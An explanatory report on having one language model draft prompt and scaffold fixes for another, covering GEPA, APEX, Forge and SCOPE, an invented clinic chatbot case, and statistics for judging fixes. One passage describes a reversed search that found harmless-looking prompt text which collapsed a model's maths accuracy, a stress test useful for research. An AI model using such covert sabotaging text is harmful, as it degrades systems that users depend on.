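# Using One Language Model to Propose Fixes for Another Model's Behaviour

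## What it means for one model to prescribe a fix for another

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and automated office workers on these models. How such a system behaves depends mainly on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the text the model receives when it runs, including standing instructions from the company that deploys it. When the system gives bad answers, someone has to decide what to change, and developers increasingly ask a second language model to draft the change.

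The *target model* is the model whose behaviour needs correcting. The *proposing model* writes the suggested change. Many workflows add a *judge model*, which grades the target model's outputs or the proposed changes in place of a person. One model can fill more than one of these roles. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) ran controlled experiments in which small models revised their own instructions. In other work, the proposing model is stronger than the target. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, Yuan and Qian (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write prompts for a smaller Qwen model, whose weights stayed fixed.

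### Finding, explaining and prescribing

Discussions of "fixing" a model often conflate three acts. Finding a defect means establishing that an output is wrong, as in "this answer was unsafe". Explaining it means naming the cause, as in "the instructions never mention pregnancy". Prescribing means stating a concrete change that somebody can apply (a *prescriptive fix*), as in "add this sentence to the instructions".

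Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, and 17 of them had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. In one team's user tests, a woman found the chatbot patronising. The team accepted her complaint but could not tell from it whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Other teams could not tell what to fix from numerical scores, because a low score can come from the prompt, the document search, the model or some combination.

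The step from explanation to prescription can also fail. In He's words, "A diagnosis can name a cause without the revision repairing anything." Some workflows therefore separate diagnosis from revision. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), the proposing model first obtains a diagnostic report that summarises recurring failures in the target model's answers to a whole set of examples, before rewriting the prompt.

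The finding often comes from *expert review*, in which people qualified in the subject inspect the target model's outputs, mark defects and often give reasons. A doctor or lawyer can do this without knowing how to reword a prompt, and the proposing model then does the rewording.

### What a developer can change without retraining

The most common place for a fix is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the target model receives before every conversation or task. A developer can also edit a *rule document*, a readable text of decision rules or policy that the model or a program is meant to follow. Another option is to swap the worked examples that show the model what a good answer looks like. The *scaffold*, which some authors call a harness, is the surrounding program that controls what the model is shown, the order in which it is called and which tools it has.

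*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao et al., 2026) sorts changes to a model's scaffold into three groups: the text the model sees, the tools it can use, and the control logic that runs around it. On one task, processing a company's budget requests, a small model with a generic scaffold got 75.0% of the test cases right. A proposing model then wrote a step-by-step procedure, cut down the list of tools, and added a check that blocks the small model from sending the same message to the same person twice. With its weights unchanged, the small model's accuracy rose to 98.3%, slightly above the 97.3% of a far more expensive model with the generic scaffold.

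The alternative is to change the weights by further training, usually called fine-tuning. An early system of this kind is AdaTest, which Microsoft described in 2022 in *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*. GPT-3 suggested test sentences, people kept the valid ones, and the developers then trained the target model on the sentences it got wrong. In one case the target, a classifier, labelled harmless statements about immigration as negative. Training removed that error, but the classifier then labelled almost every statement about immigration as neutral, including hostile ones. A second round of tests exposed the new error, and more training corrected it.

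A change to the text can overshoot in the same way, but anyone can read the new sentence, guess where it will go wrong, and delete it. A change to the weights is visible only in the model's behaviour. From here on, this report mainly covers changes to text and scaffold, and discusses retraining mostly for comparison.

### An invented case: the clinic's chatbot

A dermatology clinic runs a chatbot. The system prompt instructs the target model to explain treatments in plain language, keep answers short and offer an appointment at the end. A patient writes that two creams have not helped her severe acne. The chatbot recommends isotretinoin capsules, mentions dry lips as a side effect and offers an appointment. It does not ask whether she is or could become pregnant.

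Although the clinic is invented, isotretinoin is a real drug, and the omission is serious. The US drug regulator, the FDA, warns of an extremely high risk of life-threatening birth defects if a patient becomes pregnant while taking it in any amount, even briefly. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS*, American patients can get the drug only through a restricted programme in which prescribers, pharmacies and patients must all enrol.

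A dermatologist at the clinic reads a batch of transcripts. She marks one reply as unsafe, notes beside it that the chatbot must ask about pregnancy first, and finds the same omission in several other conversations.

An engineer then looks for the cause. The target model may not know that isotretinoin can harm a fetus, so the engineer asks it directly. It answers correctly, which makes it more likely that nothing in the system prompt tells the model to ask about pregnancy.

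The engineer now gives the marked transcripts, the dermatologist's notes and the current system prompt to two proposing models, and asks each for one new instruction. One model writes a broad instruction to ask every patient about pregnancy before discussing any treatment. The other writes a narrower one: before recommending a drug that can harm a fetus, ask whether the patient is pregnant or could become pregnant, and if the answer is yes or unclear, recommend nothing and refer the patient to a clinician. Both instructions read well, but the dermatologist immediately rejects the broad one because it would require asking a seventy-year-old man with a wart about pregnancy.

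The engineer adds the narrow instruction to a copy of the system prompt and runs it on the marked conversations and on new ones that the dermatologist has written. In one of these, a patient asks about "strong acne capsules" and never names the drug. Real patients may well write this way. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, a study with a patient among its authors, used a hypothetical 23-year-old on isotretinoin who fears she is pregnant and doesn't name the drug in her first message. In another new conversation, a woman asks about sunscreen, where a question about pregnancy would be out of place. A judge model sorts the replies and the dermatologist checks its sorting. The chatbot asks about pregnancy in every conversation where it should and in no others, so the clinic adopts the instruction and keeps the old prompt on file.

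### Which faults lie in the instructions

The clinic was lucky that its fault lay in the text and could be repaired with a sentence. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) classify such faults under six headings in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*. They drew the headings from research papers and model providers' guidelines, so the list shows what kinds of defect exist but not how common each one is.

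| Category | An example of the defect | A usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and intent | "Generate test cases", with no format, scope or criteria | State the format, the coverage and what counts as success |
| Input and content | The prompt asserts something false about a piece of code, and the model reasons from it | Check the facts before they go in |
| Structure and formatting | The main question comes before the rules that govern it | Put background first, then rules, then the question |
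| Context and memory | An instruction from early in a long session drops out of view | Repeat it with every query |
| Performance and efficiency | Twenty complete code files in one prompt | Cut what the task does not need |
| Maintainability and engineering | A developer corrects one copy of a prompt and misses another | Keep a single copy |

The clinic's defect belongs to the first row, where Tian and colleagues call it an underspecified constraint. Models often supply what their instructions leave out, but they are less reliable for requirements like this one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, wrote prompts that left out some of 60 plausible requirements and checked whether models from 2024 and early 2025 met them anyway. The models met an unstated requirement almost without fail in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply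 only in certain situations, such as the requirement to ask about pregnancy before certain drugs. Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the prompts grew to hold more requirements.

*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) sorted the failures in 1,200 records of agents at work (agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools). It also traced the main kinds of failure to system prompts that didn't specify the expected behaviour. Its method looks for this kind of ambiguity, though, so the finding is less independent than it seems.

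Other faults come from the model or the software that runs it. Tian and colleagues mention limited context length, weak instruction following and a tendency to make things up. They also treat defects as relative to a particular deployment, so a prompt may be defective with one model but not with another.

It is hard to tell from a failure alone whether a model lacked information or ability. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote configuration files for cloud computing, and 14 of them still failed an automated policy check after a round of repairs. When the experimenters added the text of the policy to the prompt, 11 of the 14 passed. The check required particular names that the original request never mentioned. Closer inspection found errors in the benchmark behind the other three failures, which had looked like failures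 of ability. These errors included two rules that contradicted themselves. This small sample therefore contained no clear case of missing ability.

Some failures do come from a real lack of ability. In the scaffold experiments of Yang and colleagues, the smallest model scored zero on two of the seven tasks both before and after the search for a better scaffold. Of the 21 pairs of task and model, 16 improved significantly, and the more capable models gained more. Further training has limits too. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that retrains small models automatically, stopped at 48.6% on one task because the remaining errors came from missing knowledge, which more training data could not supply to a model of that size.

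A proposing model that does not distinguish failures caused by the prompt from failures with other causes will keep adding instructions to a prompt that is not at fault. Two recent systems have rules against this. *SkillClaw* (2026) tells its editing model to check first whether a failure came from the written instructions, the agent or the environment. If the instructions already contained the right information and the agent did not use it, *SkillClaw* attributes the failure to the agent. *Skill Transfer* (2026) forbids further written guidance when an earlier patch has left a gap unchanged. The next patch must use a different mechanism and replace the old instruction.

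### Cheap to write, hard to verify

The method is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Developers cannot retrain many of the best models because the providers do not release the weights (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*). Where fine-tuning is possible, it takes substantial effort, and a new model version can force developers to repeat it, according to teams interviewed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Of the 20 teams interviewed, all with agents in use or on trial, 14 relied on prompting off-the-shelf models.

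Expert time is the other constraint. In a wider survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of respondents relied on people to check outputs and 52% used judge models; many did both. One participant in the interviews of van der Maden and colleagues said that "humans don't scale", and others complained of the cost of recruiting specialists. If a dermatologist has an hour to spare, it makes sense to use it for marking transcripts and let a model do the drafting. Full automation was still rare when Pan and colleagues collected their data in 2025. 45% of respondents drafted system prompts by hand with a model's help, and only 9% used prompt optimisation, in which a program has a model rewrite the prompt and scores the versions to find a better one.

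A proposing model will produce a plausible remedy for almost anything, but the remedy may not work. Rzig, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirically-grounded tool for Automatic Prompt Linting and Repair*, used a language model to rewrite flawed prompts from open-source software. The rewriting removed bias from 68.29% of the biased prompts, but it protected only 41.81% of those open to prompt injection (an attack in which a user hides instructions in their text) and improved 37.1% of those that performed poorly.

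A higher score does not show that the explanation offered with a fix was correct. Melcer and colleagues ran prompt optimisation on three sets of hard questions and, in some runs, deliberately gave the proposing model wrong answers as if they were right. They found no significant loss of accuracy. Their best guess is that the rewritten prompts helped in general ways, such as by asking for step-by-step reasoning, and depended little on any particular mistake.

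Rong He found something similar in the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each of 145 changes began with a model reading the record of one failed task. The changes repaired that task 8.3% of the time and the agent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time, so there was no sign that they were aimed at the failure the model had read about. The model was asked for general improvements, which weakens the comparison somewhat. In He's own experiments, relevant feedback raised one small model's repair rate by 20 percentage points, so feedback can influence a fix, but a fluent diagnosis is poor evidence that the feedback did so.

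A single failure also doesn't show how broadly a fix should apply. Yuan and Qian describe a program that answered a quiz question with "Michael J. Fox" when the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox". A model proposing a fix could reasonably conclude that the program should always give full birth names. That rule would correct this answer but make the program get the next question wrong, which asks for the professional name of the actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson, "Whoopi Goldberg". The clinic's instruction was also too broad, and the dermatologist caught the problem only because the man with the wart was easy to imagine.

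## How a defect becomes a proposed change

The clinic's engineer asked for two proposals and tested one. Research systems automate this process and repeat it many times. Most run the target model on some cases, show its failures to a proposing model, test the new text that model writes, and start again from the versions that did well.

### Prompt rewriting from 2022 to 2023

*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) traces the methods to 2022, when Yongchao Zhou and colleagues showed a language model worked examples of a task and had it write candidate instructions. The model wrote these from correct examples rather than from the target model's mistakes, so the procedure had little to do with defects.

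In 2023, Reid Pryzant and colleagues introduced a method in which a model reads cases that the current prompt got wrong, criticises the prompt in words, and edits it to address the criticism. The method keeps a few of the best prompts after each round. They called the criticism a "gradient", after the calculation used in training to determine which way to adjust a model's weights. Melcer and colleagues dispute that comparison, having given a proposing model wrong answers and seen no significant drop in performance.

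Also in 2023, Chengrun Yang and colleagues gave the proposing model a list of earlier instructions with their scores and asked it for a new instruction. The scores showed which wordings had done well, but not why the others had failed.

### GEPA step by step

Much of the later work builds on GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) or measures itself against it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from a target system with simple prompts, a set of cases, and a program that returns both a score and a comment in words. The developer also sets a limit on the number of runs. GEPA divides the cases into a feedback set, which supplies the failures to learn from, and a validation set, which serves only to compare prompts. It then works as follows:

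1. Pick a prompt from the pool. At the start, the pool holds only the original.
2. Draw a few cases at random from the feedback set (three in the original experiments) and run the target model on them.
3. For each case, collect the model's input, reasoning and output, the score, and the written feedback. The feedback might be a compiler's error message, a list of the requirements that a reply broke, or a person's explanation of the grade.
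4. Give all this to the proposing model, together with the current prompt, and ask for a new prompt. If the system uses several prompts for several steps, GEPA edits one of them at a time, in turn.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few cases. If the average score has not risen, discard it.
6. If the score has risen, add the new prompt to the pool and run it on the whole validation set.
7. Repeat until the runs are used up, then return the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

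One of the test tasks was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The written feedback listed the articles the system had still not found. The original prompt for the second search only named the input and output fields. GEPA's version contained instructions to look for what the first search had missed and to avoid rephrasing the question.

The test in step 5 is meant to save money by running only three cases, whereas the validation set for HotpotQA had 300. However, three cases are too few to distinguish a good rewrite from a lucky one. Full validation can catch a lucky rewrite later, but a good rewrite that happens to do badly on its three cases is discarded before reaching that stage.

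### Keeping every prompt that is best at something

A search that always edits the prompt with the highest average score tends to get stuck, because it keeps refining one idea. GEPA also keeps prompts that are best on particular cases. It removes any prompt that another one *dominates*, meaning the other scores at least as well on every case and better on at least one. The remaining prompts with the top score on at least one case form the *Pareto front*.

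Suppose the clinic from the previous section has three prompts and four test conversations. A score of 1 means the chatbot asked about pregnancy when it should have, or didn't ask when it was irrelevant.

| Test conversation | A: original prompt | B: ask every patient | C: ask if the patient names isotretinoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient asks for isotretinoin by name | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient asks for "strong acne capsules" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
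| Woman asks about sunscreen | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Man of seventy asks about a wart | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

C matches A on three conversations and beats it on the first, so A drops out. B has the same average as A but stays, because no other prompt handles the capsules. GEPA then picks the next prompt to edit at random, weighting each by the number of conversations on which it has the top score. That number is two for B and three for C, so GEPA picks B with probability 2/5 and C with probability 3/5. A search that used only averages would never return to B, even though B contains the missing idea.

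If the runs ended here, however, GEPA would return C, which has the highest average score. *GEPA in depth*, a guide from DSPy, a programming library that includes the method, states, "The frontier is for exploration; the aggregate is for selection." The clinic would get a chatbot that recommends the capsules without asking about pregnancy, because the average gives a dangerous omission the same weight as a pointless question about a wart. A developer who wants dangerous errors to count for more has to build that into the scores or require that certain cases always pass.

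In the original experiments, Agrawal and colleagues tested three ways of searching for better prompts on four tasks. Average scores rose by 12.4 points with the Pareto front, 6.1 points when they always edited the best prompt, and 5.1 points when they kept the best four.

### The original comparison with reinforcement learning

Developers who can change a model's weights often use reinforcement learning, which runs the model many times and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They tested both on Qwen3 8B, a small open model, which also wrote its own new prompts. GRPO had 24,000 runs for each task.

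| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions about the output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
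| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks with about a sixth as many runs. Most of its runs were for validation. It needed between 79 and 737 runs on training cases to reach its best result.

Results varied widely between tasks. GEPA gained 20 points on HotpotQA but less than 2 on IFBench, and reinforcement learning (GRPO) was clearly better on AIME-2025. Surprisingly, after 24,000 runs GRPO had gained only one point on HotpotQA and had lost one on IFBench. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap. In the main comparison, GRPO trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, but GEPA kept a similar lead when GRPO trained all the weights on a version of HoVer.

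Agrawal and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights OpenAI does not release. GEPA raised the model's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while the best rival prompt optimiser reached 59.1. The GEPA runs on this model cost $86 in total. Prompts that GEPA had written with and for Qwen3 8B, reused unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0.

Other groups have found smaller advantages for GEPA. In *APEX*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) gave several methods the same budget of 5,000 scored outputs on three tasks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, GEPA averaged 54.5% and Pryzant's 2023 method averaged 53.6%. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the averages were 45.1% and 45.2%. GEPA beat the starting prompt in only five of ten comparisons by Zhou and Cheng. A later section covers how well its gains hold on new cases.

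### Which failures the proposing model sees

GEPA draws its cases at random, which is wasteful if many of the failures have nothing to do with the prompt. Wang and colleagues' system, APEX, classifies each case by how the last five prompts tested on it performed. A case is *easy* if all of them passed, *hard* if all failed, and *mixed* if the results differ. APEX prioritises learning from mixed cases that the current prompt fails, since a recent prompt got them right and a change of wording can evidently fix them.

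Wang and colleagues then varied which cases the proposing model was given, using IFBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The starting prompt scored 38.5%. The full method reached 52.3%, and drawing failures at random from all the data reached 42.9%. When the proposing model was given only hard cases, the score fell to 30.3%. They attribute this drop to the prompt filling up with advice for narrow exceptions at the expense of everything else.

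This is a drawback for defects reported by experts. A newly reported defect counts as hard because the only prompt tried so far fails on it, and it stays hard until a rewrite happens to fix it. It may also be the most serious failure in the set. A team using APEX for repair would need to make sure that such cases continued to appear.

Another approach is to look for a common cause before changing anything. In APEX, the proposing model receives five failures at once and must name the root cause behind most of them. It chooses between two broad headings: the prompt is vague about what counts as a good answer, or it leaves out how to do the task. A deployed system described later sorts failures by whether a rule is missing, wrong or in conflict with another.

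Yuan and Qian keep a running list of causes of failure in Forge, the system behind the "Michael J. Fox" example. A model reads each failed run and files it under an existing cause, creates a new one, or rewords one that is too narrow. In one run, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It missed one because it looked only at the first page of results. Later, an agent accepted only two of ten payment requests on Venmo for the same reason. Forge filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search", which isn't specific to either app.

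When the prompts stop improving, Forge uses the list to write new training cases. Some test whether the correction works in a new setting or is wrongly applied where it shouldn't be. Others change the one detail that decides the answer, or add distractions. After the Fox failure, for example, Forge created a question whose answer was the full name of the musician who wrote "Manic Monday" as "Christopher", and placed that answer among articles about other people called Prince. A second model checks each new case before it enters the training set.

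On eight tasks, rewriting prompts without new cases raised the average score from 55.7 to 64.2. Adding new cases modelled on randomly chosen old ones lowered it to 62.4. With the list of causes it rose to 68.2, and with the four kinds of variation to 72.2. The new cases also helped other methods, raising GEPA's score on HotpotQA, for instance, from 66 to 75. Extra cases therefore seem to help when they test a known weakness, and may lower scores when they only increase the number of cases.

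Systems also differ on whether to show successes to the proposing model. By default, the DSPy version of GEPA removes every case with a perfect score from the batch first, to keep comments on good runs from prompting changes to behaviour that already works. Zhou and Cheng allow successes alongside failures so that the model can see what it must preserve. Both choices are meant to avoid regressions, but neither project compares the two.

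### Patches and full rewrites

GEPA and Forge ask for a complete replacement prompt. This lets the proposing model reorganise the text, but it can also lose an old rule without anyone noticing. APEX restricts the change to one place. A first call to the model quotes the passage at fault, explains the weakness and gives an editing instruction. A second call carries out the edit and must leave all other instructions alone, apart from smoothing the sentences nearby. (The deployed system whose grading signal failed, also described later, separates critic, author and auditor.)

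The patches in *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), a system for agents, are even smaller. When an agent hits an error or finishes part of a task, a model writes one to three lines to add to the agent's system prompt. A second model call classifies the addition as useful only for the current task or worth keeping for later ones. The agent can therefore benefit from a fix while it is still working on the task that prompted it.

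Patches accumulate, so once SCOPE has more than ten lasting rules on one subject, a model resolves contradictions, deletes rules that a broader one already covers, and merges those that overlap. Pei and colleagues give an example in which eleven rules about efficiency are reduced to five. The placement of the rules also affected accuracy. On GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks, accuracy was 46.1% with the new rules in the system prompt and 41.2% with the same kind of rules in the user's message. The agents made fewer errors when the rules were in the user's message, but Pei and colleagues think the agents followed them too strictly and gave up early.

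None of these studies compared patches with rewrites while keeping everything else the same. APEX beat GEPA by 60.5% to 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its final prompt for IFBench was less than half as long as GEPA's. But the two systems also choose their cases differently, so the result is weak evidence for patches.

### Instructions against case-specific fixes

A proposing model that is shown three failures can easily write a prompt that covers only those three. Several groups have published the text they give the model, and most of these texts include wording meant to prevent this.

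APEX instructs the model to propose the single most useful change that will generalise, and not to "quote or directly reference" the failed cases. If an example is essential, the model must invent a new one. Forge similarly instructs its model to "Prefer reusable guidance over example-specific patches" and warns against fitting the prompt to one entity or one answer. Forge must also ignore the topic, names and wording of a failure when filing it under a cause.

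SCOPE seeks both specific and general rules. For errors, its instructions call for a line that will "target the exact error cause". For successful steps that could have gone better, one version of the instructions includes "Look for PATTERNS that generalize beyond this single instance", but also calls for specific terms and sources wherever a rule concerns a particular field. SCOPE relies on the later sorting step to keep a narrow rule from persisting after its task ends.

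GEPA goes furthest in encouraging specific detail. It tells the model to "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, because the target model may not have that information later. It also tells the model to include any general strategy that worked. The resulting HotpotQA prompt contains sound general advice about second searches, followed by an example about the population of the Madeira archipelago that looks like a leftover from a training question.

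Both policies have merit. A dermatology chatbot may well need a list of drugs that harm a fetus, and a ban on specifics could exclude it. The wording of the instructions is also a weak safeguard on its own. When Wang and colleagues showed the proposing model only hard cases, without changing its instructions, the prompt still became too narrow.

### Several proposals at once

The original GEPA waits for each proposal to pass or fail before it starts the next. According to Zhou and Cheng, the GEPA team published a version in July 2026 that revises several prompts in parallel. Every revision that passes the small test still goes through full validation before the pool changes.

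A post on the project's website, GEPA (2026), describes a related method called Combee, which processes larger batches of reflections. It gives each reflection several chances to influence the new prompt, so a useful one is less likely to be overlooked. Combee measures the delay at a few batch sizes and picks the largest that still saves a worthwhile amount of time.

Zhou and Cheng postpone full validation until they have a pool of 100 prompts. In each round they take up to five prompts and run each on 15 training cases. They form five groups of three from the saved results, each with at least one failure, and send each group to the proposing model separately. A rewritten prompt joins the pool if it beats the original on the three cases used to propose it, and it can then be rewritten itself. Once the pool is full, they choose 20 prompts for full validation and keep the best.

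The tests of this method used two small models on five tasks. In one version, a simple neural network chose the 20 prompts by predicting their scores and favouring unfamiliar wording. This version beat GEPA in nine of ten comparisons, and a version that picked the prompts at random beat GEPA in eight. GEPA had 30 full validations, so it did not lose for lack of validation. When the neural network and random choice were compared with each other, each won five of ten comparisons, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having a large and varied pool of prompts.

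Choosing from a large pool of prompts can yield one that performs worse than the starting prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B on IFBench, the prompt that scored best on validation among 20 randomly chosen prompts scored 28.1% on the final test, while the starting prompt scored 31.0%.

### Choosing between rival proposals

The most common method is to run every proposal on the same cases and compare the scores. This measures what the target model does, but an average can hide differences between proposals. For example, if one prompt succeeds 80% of the time on one question and 40% on another, and a second prompt does the reverse, both average 60%.

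*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect by splitting the variation in scores into two parts. The first comes from chance, since the same model with the same prompt can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If the true success rate is *p* and the model answers *M* times, the variance of the measured rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*, so more runs reduce this part. The second comes from true differences between the prompts, and only this part helps in choosing a prompt.

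Adding more questions also reduces the effect of chance, but Gao and colleagues found that it shrinks the true differences between prompts' average scores too, because different questions favour different prompts. Their search for a better prompt made no progress on 30 competition mathematics problems. When they kept only the two problems on which the candidate prompts differed most, the search produced a prompt that also helped on other reasoning tests. A larger set did not cause this problem on IFBench, where a prompt that helps with one request usually helps with others.

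The best cases for finding a fix may be poor cases for judging it, because cases picked to separate the candidates will exaggerate how much the choice matters elsewhere. APEX selects cases in a similar way, comparing candidates on 100 cases per round and concentrating on mixed ones. It reserves some places for cases that already pass, and increases their share as the prompt improves, to detect regressions.

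Another method, which takes less compute, is to have a model read the proposals and pick one. SCOPE generates two candidate lines and asks GPT-4.1 to choose between them without running either first. The criteria, in order, are whether the line addresses the problem, whether the agent can act on it, whether it will be useful elsewhere, whether it is short, and whether it repeats an existing rule.

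Adding this step raised the score on GAIA from 41.2% to 44.2%, a gain of five tasks out of 165 that could easily be luck. SCOPE's headline result is 57.0%, against 32.7% for the unmodified agent. To get that figure, Pei and colleagues ran two versions of SCOPE, one that favoured speed and one that favoured thoroughness, and counted a task as solved if either succeeded. The two versions scored 44.9% and 46.1% on their own. The unmodified agent also had two attempts at each task, but a user who needs one answer would have to know which version to trust.

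Reading can also miss how a particular model will react to words that look harmless. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA in reverse, so that it looked for prompts that lowered the score without contradicting the task. One prompt it found mentions that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. A reader would probably have called these additions irrelevant but not disastrous, yet with them in the prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model had copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

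Developers can also merge proposals instead of choosing between them. GEPA does this for systems with several prompts. If two candidates descend from the same ancestor and contain improvements to different prompts, GEPA can combine the improved prompts. With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the average score from 65.2 to 66.4. With Qwen3 8B, it lowered the average from 54.9 to 52.4, and the score on IFBench fell from 38.6 to 28.2, below that of the original prompt. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges, which they had not adjusted for this model. Whatever the cause, earlier scores for two separate changes do not show that the combination works.

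Finally, a developer can ask experts. GEPA can pass an expert's written explanations to the proposing model, but it chooses the winner by score alone. The clinic's dermatologist had a direct say in the choice, and rejected the broad instruction before anyone had run it. An expert can also notice that a rule is medically wrong even though it passes every test, or that one failure matters more than ten others. But she cannot tell from a rule's text whether the target model will follow it, and she is no more likely than another reader to spot the effect of a remark about honey. Her judgement is most useful on the few proposals that have already done well in a test, when she can read the target model's new replies.

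## What a test on a limited number of cases can establish

The clinic adopted its new instruction after the chatbot handled a small set of conversations correctly. Future patients will write things that weren't in that set, so the test is only a sample of how the chatbot will behave with the instruction. Simple statistics show how misleading such a sample can be.

### Recoveries, regressions and churn

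Suppose a developer runs the old prompt and the new one on the same cases. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compare the results case by case. *R* is the number of recoveries, which were wrong before the fix and right after it. *G* is the number of regressions, which were right before and wrong after. From these they calculate:

- net change = *R* − *G*
- churn = *R* + *G*

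Many projects report only the change in accuracy, which is the net change divided by the number of cases. As an example, Mitra and Mahmud compare a revision that corrects two cases and breaks none with another that corrects ten and breaks eight. On 100 cases, both raise accuracy by two points, but the second introduces eight new failures. The example is realistic, since churn was at least five times the net change in five of their nine comparisons.

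Some churn is unrelated to the fix, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, repeatedly ran one unchanged instruction on 600 school mathematics problems. Up to 9.8% of the outcomes differed between two runs, even though they had set the model to always choose the most likely next word. A developer can measure this background churn by running the old prompt twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, which compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference.

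### Do the fixes outnumber the breakages?

The usual test for a before-and-after comparison is the paired sign test, also known as the exact McNemar test. It ignores every case whose outcome stayed the same. If the new prompt is neither better nor worse overall, each remaining case is equally likely to be a recovery or a regression, like the toss of a fair coin. The *p*-value is the probability that *R* + *G* tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed cases did. When *R* is larger than *G*, this is:

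*p* = 2 × P(at least *R* heads in *R* + *G* tosses)

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

| Fixed (*R*) | Broken (*G*) | Net change | Churn | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 8 | +2 | 18 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0 | +5 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | +6 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 3 | +12 | 18 | 0.008 |

Two fixes with no breakages are weak evidence, since two coin tosses match half the time. Without any breakages, it takes at least six fixes to reach statistical significance. Fixing 15 cases and breaking 3 is strong evidence that the new prompt is better on balance, but the test, like an average score, gives no extra weight to a dangerous failure.

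When few cases change, a normal approximation, a common shortcut, can disagree with an exact test. If a prompt fixes 5 of 25 cases and breaks none, the approximate 95% interval for the gain runs from 4 to 36 points, which seems to rule out zero. The exact test gives *p* = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026), a study of language models repairing robot-control models, uses the exact test's result when the two disagree.

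The test also assumes that the cases are independent. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026), each programming task supplied five pairs of runs, and pairs from the same task are not independent. The paper therefore also reports how many tasks, rather than pairs, gained or lost. The clinic would have the same problem if its engineer wrote five paraphrases of the isotretinoin request, because a prompt that handles one will probably handle the others.

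Comparing the prompts case by case is still worthwhile because it removes much of the noise that comes from some cases being harder than others. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When two models each solve about half the problems, the difference between them must reach 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems. A paired analysis lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

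A developer can work out in advance how many cases a test needs. If the old and new prompts give different results on a fifth of cases, about 150 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points with the same probability takes about 600 cases, which is more than most expert reviewers could mark in a week.

### How little "nothing broke" proves

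Suppose the new prompt still gets all 20 previously correct test cases right. If it breaks a fraction *r* of such cases in general, the chance that it breaks none of the 20 is (1 − *r*)^20. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 14%. At 95% confidence, the test cannot rule out a prompt that breaks nearly one in seven of the cases that used to work.

This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Ruling out a breakage rate above 5% takes 59 cases without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. Both figures assume that the cases are a random sample of what users will ask.

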